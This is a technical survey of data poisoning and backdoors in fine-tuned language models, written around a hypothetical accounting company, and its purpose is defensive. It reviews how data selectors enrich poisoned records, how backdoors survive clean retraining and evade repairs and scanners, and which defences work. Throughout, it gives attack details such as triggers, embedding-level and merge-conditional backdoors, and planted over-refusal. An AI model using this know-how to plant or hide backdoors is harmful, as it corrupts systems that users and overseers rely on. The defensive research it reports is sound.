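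$$E = \frac{\text{poisoned share of the selected records}}{\text{poisoned share of the whole pool}} = \frac{\text{fraction of poison that survives}}{\text{fraction of all records kept}}$$

The ratio is above 1 when selection raises the poisoned share of the data and below 1 when selection lowers it. In one test, 93 of 1,488 records contained insecure code. The DEITA selector kept 223 records, including all 93, so the poisoned share rose from 6 to 42 per cent. The ratio was 6.67, the highest possible when a selector keeps 15 per cent of the pool.

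The main results, all for selectors that kept the top 15 per cent, varied widely:

| Planted behaviour | Selector | What it scores | Enrichment ratio | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | Difficulty | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | Quality | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | Quality | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.072 |
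| False facts | AlpaGasus | Quality | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.003 |
| Insecure code | DEITA | Quality | 6.67 | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Insecure code | IFD | Difficulty | 0 | Not trained |

No selector was safe in general. DEITA slightly diluted the refusals but kept every insecure-code record, and IFD did the opposite. General ability barely changed in the damaged models, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

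Tailoring the records made a large difference, as IFD's ratio for the refusal poison was only 1.21 without it. A better scoring model also made matters worse. The ratio for false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the model behind IFD grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

When less of the pool was poisoned, the ratio rose, but poison made up a smaller share of the selected records. In tests that kept only the top 5 per cent, the ratio was 7.04 when 10 per cent of the pool was poisoned and 12.81 when 0.5 per cent was. Multiplying each ratio by its poison rate shows that poison made up about 70 per cent of the selected records in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

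Ren and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 625 clean records and 200 false-fact records that IFD had chosen. As a control, they repeated the training with 200 false-fact records drawn at random from the same poisoned set. The truthfulness score fell by 0.055 both times. In this single comparison, the records IFD chose were no more harmful than random ones, and the damage came from the large number of poisoned records it let in.

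Selection can never increase the number of poisoned records, only their share. Suppose the company's pool of 50,000 contains 100 poisoned records and a selector keeps 7,500. Combining the measured ratios with the fitted equation gives these estimates:

| Enrichment ratio | Poisoned records kept | Estimated ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (AlpaGasus, false facts) | 3 | Below 1% |
| 1 (random selection) | 15 | 34% |
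| 3.59 (DEITA, false facts, different scoring model) | 54 | 86% |
| 6.67 (DEITA, insecure code) | 100 | 86% |

The estimates suggest that choosing 7,500 records at random could be safer than using a selector that favours poisoned records. However, they assume that enough matching refusals survive, and the study didn't test the selectors on this kind of backdoor.

### Checking one selector against another

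Ren and colleagues propose a two-part defence called CONCERT. The first part, which depends on the supplier records described above, counts how many of each supplier's records the selector kept and calculates how likely a count that high would be by chance.

If a supplier wrote 1,000 of the company's 50,000 records and the selector keeps 7,500, random selection would keep about 150 of that supplier's records, with a standard deviation of 11. A count of 220 would be a strong reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove an attack, since the selector could also favour records from an unusually careful supplier. The test is also weaker if an attacker spreads the poison over several accounts. With six suppliers, the stricter version detected the false-fact poison in 28.5 per cent of trials and the insecure code in 17.25 per cent.

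The second part does not require supplier names. The team adds a second selector, choosing the one whose ranking agrees least with the first's, and gives each record the worse of its two ranks. A record in the top 2 per cent on one list but only the top 60 per cent on the other therefore ranks below a record in the top 20 per cent on both. The team keeps the same number of records as before.

This combined ranking reduced the enrichment ratio for insecure code from 6.67 to zero, and the trained models wrote no insecure answers in any of three runs. For false facts, the ratio fell from 3.59 to 0.67 and the loss of truthfulness shrank by 75 per cent, though with only one training run per condition. The combined ranking kept about 90 to 96 per cent of the valuable clean records that the first selector had found, whereas using the second selector alone would have kept only 51 to 60 per cent.

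However, the combined ranking let in about 50 of the 500 false-fact records in the pool, while the second selector alone would have let in about 13. Fifty records might not spread many false beliefs, but fewer have been enough to create a backdoor. The perfect result on insecure code also depended heavily on the partner selector, IFD, which was the only candidate and had rejected all of that poison by itself. An arbitrary pair of selectors does not give the same protection, as Ren and colleagues also found.

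In a test where the attacker knew both selectors and picked the records that scored best under the combined rule, the rule still let in no insecure code. In a weaker version of the attack, the false-fact ratio rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. The tests did not include an attacker who writes new records specifically for the combined rule. Scoring a pool of 5,500 records with both selectors took about one GPU-hour, so cost is no obstacle for a company of this kind.

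### Tracing a trait back to its records

A team may know or suspect that a dataset gives a model an unwanted trait and want to find the records responsible. If the records state the trait openly, another language model can pick them out. Finding them is much harder when the only evidence is slight tendencies across thousands of ordinary answers, as in subliminal learning.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tackled this problem using data from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The poison in that data gave models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. It survived 11 data-level defences, including a judge model given exact details of how the attack worked. The dataset has poisoned and clean versions, so researchers can replace a suspect answer with a clean one and measure the effect.

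One of their methods, GradDiff, identifies the poisoned trait without a prior description of it. The detailed results below are second-hand, from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model. According to that summary, GradDiff was tested on four targets and labelled Ronald Reagan as US politics, Catholicism as devotional language, Stalin as Soviet history and the United Kingdom as British spelling. A company could use such a label to decide what to test for, even if no single record looked suspicious.

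The next task was to find the records that mattered most and replace them with their clean versions. Barlark gives these rates at which the trained model mentioned the target after the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the poisoned answers:

| How the researchers chose the answers | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| A language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, an existing tracing method | 37% |
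| SwapMagic, the new method | 31% |

Replacing 1 per cent of the answers halved the effect, so the answers' influence was very uneven. The remaining 31 per cent is still a strong bias.

The company could not easily copy this procedure because it has no clean version of each suspect answer, though it could ask a trusted model to write one. According to Barlark, the researchers describe their methods as slow and expensive and the test as unrealistically favourable, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. The results justify further research, but a company cannot yet rely on these methods to screen its data.

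Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* traces a harmful behaviour that nobody planted and that appeared during DPO training of OLMo 2, an open model family. The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. A company can do the same only if it has kept the checkpoint from before the suspect stage.

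### Harm that no single record contains

Removing the records that display a trait doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning it. Rosser and colleagues cite work in which a model trained on another model's answers picked up negative emotion, blackmail or political censorship even after researchers had filtered out the obvious examples. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A model may learn to act like the kind of assistant that would plausibly have written all the answers in its training data. If that kind of assistant usually has the trait, the remaining answers are still evidence of it.

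An attacker can use the same gap deliberately. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking data can introduce harmful behaviour without triggering a fine-tuning service's defences.

Clarke and colleagues' dilution experiments found that poisoned records can also be harmless on their own but install a backdoor when mixed with clean data. A filter that checks one record at a time can't distinguish these cases, because its result doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. It will either accept records that install a backdoor in the mixture or reject records that would have done nothing on their own.

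The company should therefore rerun its dataset-level checks on the final mixture, after all selection and filtering. It can also do control runs that leave out one supplier at a time, but a scaled-down run can give false reassurance. If 100 of the mixture's 50,000 records are poisoned, a random tenth of the mixture contains about ten of them. The fitted equation predicts an attack success rate of 13 per cent after training on that tenth and 86 per cent after training on the whole mixture. A small run should include all the records from the suspected supplier and enough from the others for comparison.

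## Limiting and repairing damage through training settings and weights

Screening lets some poisoned records through, and a few dozen might be enough to install a backdoor in the accounting company's assistant. The company can choose training settings that make the model less likely to learn from those records. If it discovers the poisoning only after training, it can try to repair the weights or go back to the trusted base model.

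### Training less

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) argues that a pretrained model learns a poisoned dataset in two phases. The model first learns the patterns that most records share, a phase the paper calls moderate fitting. It learns rare patterns later, such as the link between a trigger and the attacker's answer. If training is limited enough, the model might learn the task but not the backdoor.

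They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with three classification tasks. They tried fewer passes through the data, lower learning rates and less capacity for change. To reduce capacity, they generated all of an adapter's weights from one small network with a narrow bottleneck. When the trigger was a rare word, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to four cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.2 to 8.1 per cent. Accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.5 to 93.7 per cent.

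The same restrictions worked less well when the trigger was a whole sentence or a biblical writing style:

| Restriction | ASR, sentence trigger | Accuracy | ASR, style trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck cut from 32 to 1 | 100% → 42% | 94.6% → 92.8% | 86% → 61% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
| Passes cut from 15 to 1 | 100% → 35% | 94.6% → 90.8% | 87% → 62% | 94.3% → 93.8% |
| Learning rate cut to a fortieth | 100% → 61% | 94.8% → 91.6% | 86% → 42% | 94.2% → 91.8% |

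These attacks were not designed to get around the restrictions. An attacker who expected the restrictions could choose a trigger that the model learns early, or poison more of the data. With a bottleneck of one, raising the poison rate from 10 to 20 per cent increased the ASR of a sentence-structure trigger from 42 to 66 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that some image classifiers, described earlier, learn the poison first because they start from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already has features that are useful for the ordinary task. In their test, a pretrained image network with a low learning rate learned the task before it learned a small patch trigger. But lower learning rates and fewer passes over the training data didn't stop a trigger that was blended into the whole picture.

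The restrictions also suppress skills that the owner wants but that have few training examples. Zhu and colleagues trained one model to classify both film reviews and news, using 6,920 reviews and 464 news items. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to one lowered accuracy from 94.6 to 92.2 per cent on reviews and from 95.4 to 71.2 per cent on news. The accounting assistant might similarly fail to learn unusual tax rules, or refusals if the dataset contains only a few.

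Ordinary LoRA is not restrictive enough to provide this protection. Zhu and colleagues found that it didn't defend RoBERTa well, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that poisoned data can reliably backdoor adapters for newer models. Li and colleagues trained adapters on 440 records, 20 of them with a trigger, and got attack success rates of 56 to 96 per cent across five Llama and Qwen models. In another of their tests, training all the weights planted a backdoor that made an agent download malicious software, but LoRA did not. LoRA may therefore make it harder for small models to learn some complicated behaviours. Nobody appears to have tested the much tighter bottleneck on a current chat model.

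### Tying training to the trusted base model

Instead of limiting how much the model learns overall, the company can penalise it for giving different answers from the trusted base model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_j)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_j)\big)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every possible answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. *M* is the number of prompts on which the trainer compares the models, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

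When a question has only two possible answers, enough training without the penalty pushes the probability of the recorded answer towards 100 per cent. With β at 1, that probability settles at about 78 per cent if the base model gave the answer 50 per cent, and at about 31 per cent if the base model gave it 1.8 per cent. The penalty therefore holds back a harmful answer that the base model would almost never give, but it equally holds back a correct answer about a tax rule that the base model didn't know.

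*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found this drawback in practice. A KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment but made harmless tasks much harder to learn if they differed from what the model already did. The paper cites other work in which misalignment spread again after very little training without the penalty. A company that relies on the penalty would therefore need to keep it in every later stage.

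DPO and PPO normally use the previous stage's model as the reference, but that model may already contain a backdoor. Using the trusted base model instead would pull the model being trained away from the backdoor, provided that the base refuses harmful requests. The penalty for diverging from the reference only measures the change that the backdoor causes if the prompts used to compare the two models include the trigger. Untrusted training prompts may include it, but a separate set of trusted prompts probably won't.

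Another approach is to mix harmful requests and refusals into every stage. Lisa, one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, alternates between training on task data and safety data. When they put 200 harmful examples among 2,000 task examples, Lisa reduced the share of harmful outputs after training from 89 to 78.5 per cent in Llama-3B-Instruct and from 90 to 77.5 per cent in Qwen-4B-Instruct. Accuracy on the task was 53 to 55 per cent with or without Lisa. The task had only two possible answers, so the models did barely better than guessing, and these results are weak evidence about whether Lisa preserves task quality.

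Safety examples work well against a general loss of refusals. In a poisoned fine-tuning stage, however, they could also limit a backdoor's effect to inputs that contain its trigger, as the refusals did in the toy model, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

The company can also restrict the direction in which training moves the weights. SaLoRA identifies directions that matter for the model's refusals and keeps the adapter's changes at right angles to them. It was useful against accidental damage. After training on harmless Alpaca data, Llama-3B-Instruct refused 99 per cent of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95 per cent with ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA was far too weak against an attack in which 5 per cent of the data was openly harmful, lowering compliance with harmful requests only from 96 to 84 per cent in Llama and from 94 to 88 per cent in Qwen.

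### Defences outside their original setting

Li and colleagues also tested defences against attacks those defences were not designed to stop. One attack trained the model to comply when a request began with a long quotation. Another merged a malicious adapter with a useful one. A third, EmbedX, altered the model's internal vectors for certain words so that any of those words triggered the backdoor. The last two require the attacker to supply an adapter or a model, so they can't enter through the company's datasets alone.

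Three of the defences work on a finished model. Safe LoRA uses the difference between a raw model and its safety-trained version to estimate safe directions, then moves the adapter layers that diverge most from those directions towards them. Antidote sets to zero the weights that seem important for harmful answers. BEEAR searches for small internal changes that make the model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse despite them.

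| Defence | Attack | Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Quotation trigger | Qwen-4B | 62% | 36% |
| Safe LoRA | Quotation trigger | Llama-3B-Instruct | 80% | 70% |
| Safe LoRA | Merged adapter | Qwen-4B-Instruct | 91% | 91% |
| Safe LoRA | EmbedX, film reviews | Qwen-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Safe LoRA | EmbedX, news | Llama-1B | 100% | 0% |
| Antidote | Quotation trigger | Llama-3B-Instruct | 84% | 44% |
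| Antidote | Quotation trigger | Llama-3B | 64% | 98% |
| BEEAR | Quotation trigger | Qwen-4B | 52% | 0% |
| BEEAR | Quotation trigger | Llama-3B | 88% | 55% |

Antidote also raised Llama-3B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 4 to 88 per cent. Part of that rise may come from a broken model producing nonsense, which the team's refusal-phrase test counts as compliance.

Three further defences prepare a model before fine-tuning. Vaccine trains it to withstand disturbances to its internal signals, RepNoise scrambles its representations of harmful content, and BackdoorAlign ties refusals to a secret string that the owner adds to prompts. None stopped EmbedX. Across three models and three trigger words, the attack success rate was 100 per cent in 24 of 27 tests and 98 per cent in the other three.

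The backdoor's location in the model explains many of these failures. Safe LoRA changes only the adapter and Antidote prunes only certain layers, so neither changes the word vectors that EmbedX altered. The malicious adapter changed the feed-forward layers, but Li and colleagues believe that Safe LoRA's guide to safety mostly reflects the attention layers.

The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. The quotation tests of Antidote and Safe LoRA used only 50 harmful requests, so one reply changes ASR by two percentage points. The starting ASR for Qwen-4B-Instruct was 56 per cent in one experiment but 4 and 8 per cent in two others that used the same kind of attack. Most of the attacks were not tailored to the defence, and results for EmbedX suggest that tailoring may make a defence less effective. EmbedX's developers report that BEEAR reduced the attack's ASR from 100 to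 44.5 per cent when it lacked constraints that make its changes harder to detect, but only to 82 per cent when it included them.

### Further training on clean data

Whether clean stages erase backdoors depends heavily on what the clean data teach, as described earlier. As a deliberate repair, clean training is attractive because it needs no knowledge of the trigger. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, planted a backdoor in FLAN-T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, using poisoned film reviews from one dataset. They then trained the model on clean reviews of businesses or products:

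| Clean training data | ASR on the poisoned dataset's film reviews | ASR on other film reviews | Accuracy on the poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 72.9% | 90.6% |
| 20,000 business reviews | 86.4% | 13.2% | 89.6% |
| 20,000 product reviews | 72.4% | 14.3% | 90.0% |
| 100,000 business reviews | 52.9% | 9.3% | 88.5% |

After clean training, the backdoor remained strong on the kind of review the attacker had poisoned but mostly stopped working on other kinds. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the trigger to other words that were common in the poisoned kind of review but rare in the clean data. Even a company that knew the trigger could overestimate how well the repair had worked if it tested the model on its own clean dataset. The attack was not specifically designed to survive clean training.

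Clean training with LoRA may do even less. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, started with models that had an ASR above 95 per cent and fine-tuned them on clean classification data. ASR was between 84 and 100 per cent after LoRA and between 9 and 100 per cent after full fine-tuning, so changing every weight did not reliably lower it either.

Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure mainly to the size and direction of its changes. In their simplified linear model, clean training overrides the backdoor if the owner multiplies the adapter's change by more than

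$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{backdoor}}}{\rho_{\text{clean}}-\rho_{\text{trigger}}}\times\frac{\sigma_{\text{original}}}{\sigma_{\text{adapter}}}$$

Each σ is the most that a weight matrix can stretch any input. ρ(backdoor) measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's answer. The other two ρ terms measure how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer and how much the trigger can disturb that preference. If the first fraction is 1 and the original matrix can stretch an input 40 times as much as the adapter can, the owner has to multiply the adapter's change by more than 40. Enlarging an ordinary adapter that much can harm performance on the task, and Luong and Chen saw accuracy fall at very large multiples.

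RoRA, an alternative to LoRA, randomly hides a tenth of the original weights during training so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also discourages the adapter from following the original matrix's main directions, and enlarges the result afterwards. In a LLaMA model that classified film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100 per cent after LoRA, 33.7 per cent after full fine-tuning and 2.3 per cent after RoRA. Accuracy was 95.9, 92.2 and 93.7 per cent respectively. RoRA was weaker on a grammar task, where ASR in RoBERTa was still as high as 74.9 per cent.

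RoRA can also be sensitive to its settings. In LLaMA, when 5 per cent of the weights were hidden instead of 10 per cent, the attack success rate was still 54.1 per cent. Luong and Chen did not test attacks designed to resist RoRA.

These results suggest that the accounting company's last training stage is a poor way to remove a backdoor. That stage trains an adapter on customer logs, so a backdoor from an earlier stage could easily remain in the frozen weights. Training on a few refusals may not help either. Li and colleagues trained models with the quotation backdoor on 50 refusals, and ASR fell from 56 to 6 per cent in Qwen-4B-Instruct but rose from 82 to 88 per cent in Llama-3B-Instruct.

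### Unlearning with triggered examples

Repair works better when the defender has inputs that contain the trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first flags inputs that produce unusual internal signals, then trains an adapter to give different answers from the backdoored model on those inputs while keeping correct answers on clean ones. On film reviews, this reduced the attack success rate to at most 1.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with accuracy between 83.5 and 92.0 per cent. In BERT, training the adapter only on clean examples left the backdoors largely intact.

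Hu and colleagues also tested attacks that made the internal signals of poisoned inputs resemble those of clean ones. Against the repaired BERT model, the largest increase in ASR was from 5.8 to 12.3 per cent. This is better evidence than most repair studies provide, but it covers only one small classifier. The original attacks also poisoned 20 per cent of the training data, far more than a backdoor needs.

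### Blending weights with the base model

A company with a trusted base model can also undo part of fine-tuning without further training. Blending takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

$$W_{\text{blend}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Interpolating between the base and fine-tuned weights multiplies every change that fine-tuning made by the same factor, α, whether the change came from clean or poisoned data. Setting α to 1 keeps the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 restores the base model, and values in between shrink the changes.

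The toy model of a backdoor gives an idea of the trade-off. Before poisoning, its weights were −4 for harmful requests in general and 0 for the trigger. Afterwards they were about −2.9 and 6.1. Let the tuned model also answer an accounting question correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the base, and let that skill depend on one weight of its own:

| α | Complies with trigger | Complies without trigger | Answers the accounting question correctly |
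|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 4% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 27% |

Blending helps most if the task needs only a small part of the change while the backdoor needs nearly all of it. Here, though, any value of α that substantially weakens the backdoor also greatly lowers accuracy. Fine-mixing, a repair method that Hu and colleagues describe, trains the blended model on a small clean dataset to recover the lost accuracy.

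An attacker can prepare for blending. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) presents a backdoor designed to become active when someone merges the poisoned model with others. The researchers averaged the changes from several specialised models, one of them poisoned. With two models, giving the poisoned one a weight of 0.5, ASR was 91.7 per cent. It stayed above 87.5 per cent with three models and fell to zero with seven, when the weight was 0.14. Averaging in other specialised models differs from blending with the base alone, but the result shows that an equal blend does not guarantee safety. At a weight of 0.14, however, the company would lose most of what fine-tuning had taught its assistant.

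### Retraining suspect attention heads

Some repairs target particular parts of the network. An attention head is a component that determines how much each word in the input influences the processing of another. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, found that a trigger makes some heads focus on the input in almost identical ways. They give each head a safety score:

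$$S = 1 - \big[\alpha\,c + (1-\alpha)\,g\big]$$

Here *c* is the head's greatest similarity to another head in its layer, *g* is its influence on the model's loss relative to the most influential head, and α balances the two. With α at 0.5, a head with *c* = 0.99 and *g* = 0.8 scores about 0.1 and would count as suspicious, while one with *c* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.2 scores 0.75 and might count as safe.

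The method trains suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones. It then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads so that the backdoor doesn't return.

| Model and planted behaviour | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning step only | ASR after full repair | Clean accuracy before → after full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
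| BERT, wrong film-review label | 99.7% | 53.4% | 11.2% | 92.7% → 91.1% |
| Llama2-7B, wrong film-review label | 88.7% | 56.2% | 25.6% | 86.9% → 85.2% |
| Llama2-7B, refusing requests | 96.6% | 50.3% | 11.4% | 90.9% → 88.1% |
| Mistral-7B, refusing requests | 99.0% | 31.1% | 8.5% | 97.0% → 94.1% |
| Mistral-7B, changing the tone of answers | 95.8% | 41.3% | 25.7% | 96.1% → 92.4% |

Matching the heads therefore contributed much of the improvement, but the repaired models still responded to the trigger in roughly a tenth to a quarter of attempts, so an attacker who can retry would usually succeed. Jin and colleagues used existing attacks, none of which was designed to keep the heads dissimilar.

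The method also needs an input that contains the trigger, because the unusual similarity appears only with such inputs. Jin and colleagues propose monitoring the model in use and starting the repair when a suspicious input arrives. That could limit further harm, but the company couldn't clean the assistant before release unless it already had triggered examples.

### When to start again from the base model

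Raghuram and colleagues point out that someone with a known clean model may not need a backdoor defence, since they can use that model instead. The accounting company's base model hasn't been trained for the support task, but retraining it may still be easier than repairing the poisoned assistant.

The company can also use the base model to check whether training changed only the parts it was supposed to. If the company's recipe never trains the word vectors, they should still be identical to the base model's. A difference would point to a modified file or an undocumented training step, and the company could copy the original vectors back. Li and colleagues didn't test this against EmbedX, but it would remove the altered vectors that attack relies on.

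Retraining is simpler than targeted repair if the company still has its data and training recipe, can identify the suspect source, and can afford to repeat the affected stages. Targeted repairs are effective when they use triggered examples, which are often the poisoned training records. Once the company has found those records, it can remove them and retrain without working out which weights or attention heads they changed.

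The company should drop the whole suspect source if it can, since filtering may leave enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor again. If only a later stage is suspect, the company can restart from the checkpoint before it, but must repeat every stage that followed. Retraining on the same poisoned data does not count as a fresh start, even with a lower learning rate or a drift penalty.

Repair makes more sense if the company bought the tuned model and never had its training data, or if retraining would be too expensive. It is also reasonable if the only known problem is a general loss of refusals, because the company can test the repaired model with plain harmful requests. If the company suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, it has no comparable way to confirm that a repair worked.

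## Testing the tuned model and keeping records for rollback

After retraining or repairing its assistant, the accounting company still has to decide whether to release it. Tests can measure how often the assistant fails on the kinds of prompt the company tries, but not on other kinds.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose the company draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection, and the assistant refuses them all. If its true failure rate on that collection is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

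$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the assistant fails on less than 1 per cent of such requests. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same bound.

| Independent prompts | Failures seen | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
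| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The prompts have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the assistant responds the same way to all ten wordings, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the collection the prompts came from. Testing 3,000 plain requests would tighten the bound for plain requests to 0.1 per cent, but the failure rate with an untested trigger could still be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. Testing on real customer messages hardly helps, because if one message in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

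A good benchmark score does not rule out a backdoor. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Kerkoporta* that backdoored coding models can outperform the clean baseline on standard benchmarks. They also note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor.

### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

Malware scanners look for malicious code inside a model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats them as a first line of defence, but points out that a backdoor learned in training is part of the weights, so there is no malicious code to find.

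A backdoor scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one that needs only the model's files. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, and the scanner does no training. It relies on poisoned models having memorised some of their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

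1. The program gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words. The outputs often contain memorised training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, takes the largest group and joins the runs that recur there into longer strings.
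3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a working trigger:

$$L(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,H(x) + \zeta\,D(x)$$

*x* is a candidate, and a lower score makes it more suspicious. *A* measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. *A* tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. Entropy is about 4.6 when 100 words are equally likely and close to zero when one word is almost certain, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed reply. *D* is low when the candidate makes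 the model's usual answer improbable. The other three symbols are weights the researchers set by hand.

For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the last step uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. The model's answers normally have little in common, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, the scanner looks for a candidate that at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

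Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed hostile reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed hostile reply | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed hostile reply | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed hostile reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed hostile reply | 3 of 3 |
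| Two models from a public repository | Fixed hostile reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88 per cent) and five of the six that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply failures, the third step chose a piece of the planted reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings from the second step.

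None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although one candidate came close to the threshold. By the same calculation as before, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. The reported results for clean models also cover only the fixed-reply test.

The scanner did better than two earlier ones, but not always by much. On the Llama models with the fixed reply, it detected 83 per cent of the backdoors, compared with 77 per cent for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted reply. With about a dozen models, the difference amounts to less than one model. ICLScan detected 42 per cent, even though the researchers had given it the exact planted reply.

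### Why the detection rate may not carry over

All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same planted reply, so the 88 per cent rate is for a single backdoor and may not hold for others. The training was also unusually heavy. Half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and training continued until the model stopped improving. The attack on the accounting company's public dataset might need only about 33 poisoned records among 50,000, and the model would see each one once. A model is less likely to memorise those poisoned records, and the first step depends on memorisation.

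The scanner also had an easier task because some of the tested models responded to fragments of the trigger. In the smallest, a single token was enough about half the time. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined rarely responded to near-triggers, so a partial reconstruction would probably fail on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that they mostly studied fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context.

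The company also needs a different final test, one that measures whether a candidate trigger makes the assistant comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. Its main worry is an assistant that helps with invoice fraud when the trigger is present, and helpful answers to different requests don't resemble one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could add such tests, but they didn't evaluate this one.

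Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three leading detectors on small text classifiers with planted backdoors. They planted the backdoors using the training strength of existing benchmarks, as well as lighter and heavier training. Lighter and heavier training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, a detector's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero.

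Two of the detectors search for a trigger by following the slope of the model's loss. After light training, even the true trigger has only a modest effect, so the detector may not recognise it. After heavy training, the loss is almost flat except right at the trigger, so the detector has almost no slope to follow. The third detector is a classifier trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, and heavy training moved the weights far outside the range of those examples. These results are a good reason not to trust a detection rate measured at one training strength, although none of the three detectors is the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

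*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) compared a range of techniques on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement about the date, when they already knew the planted action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

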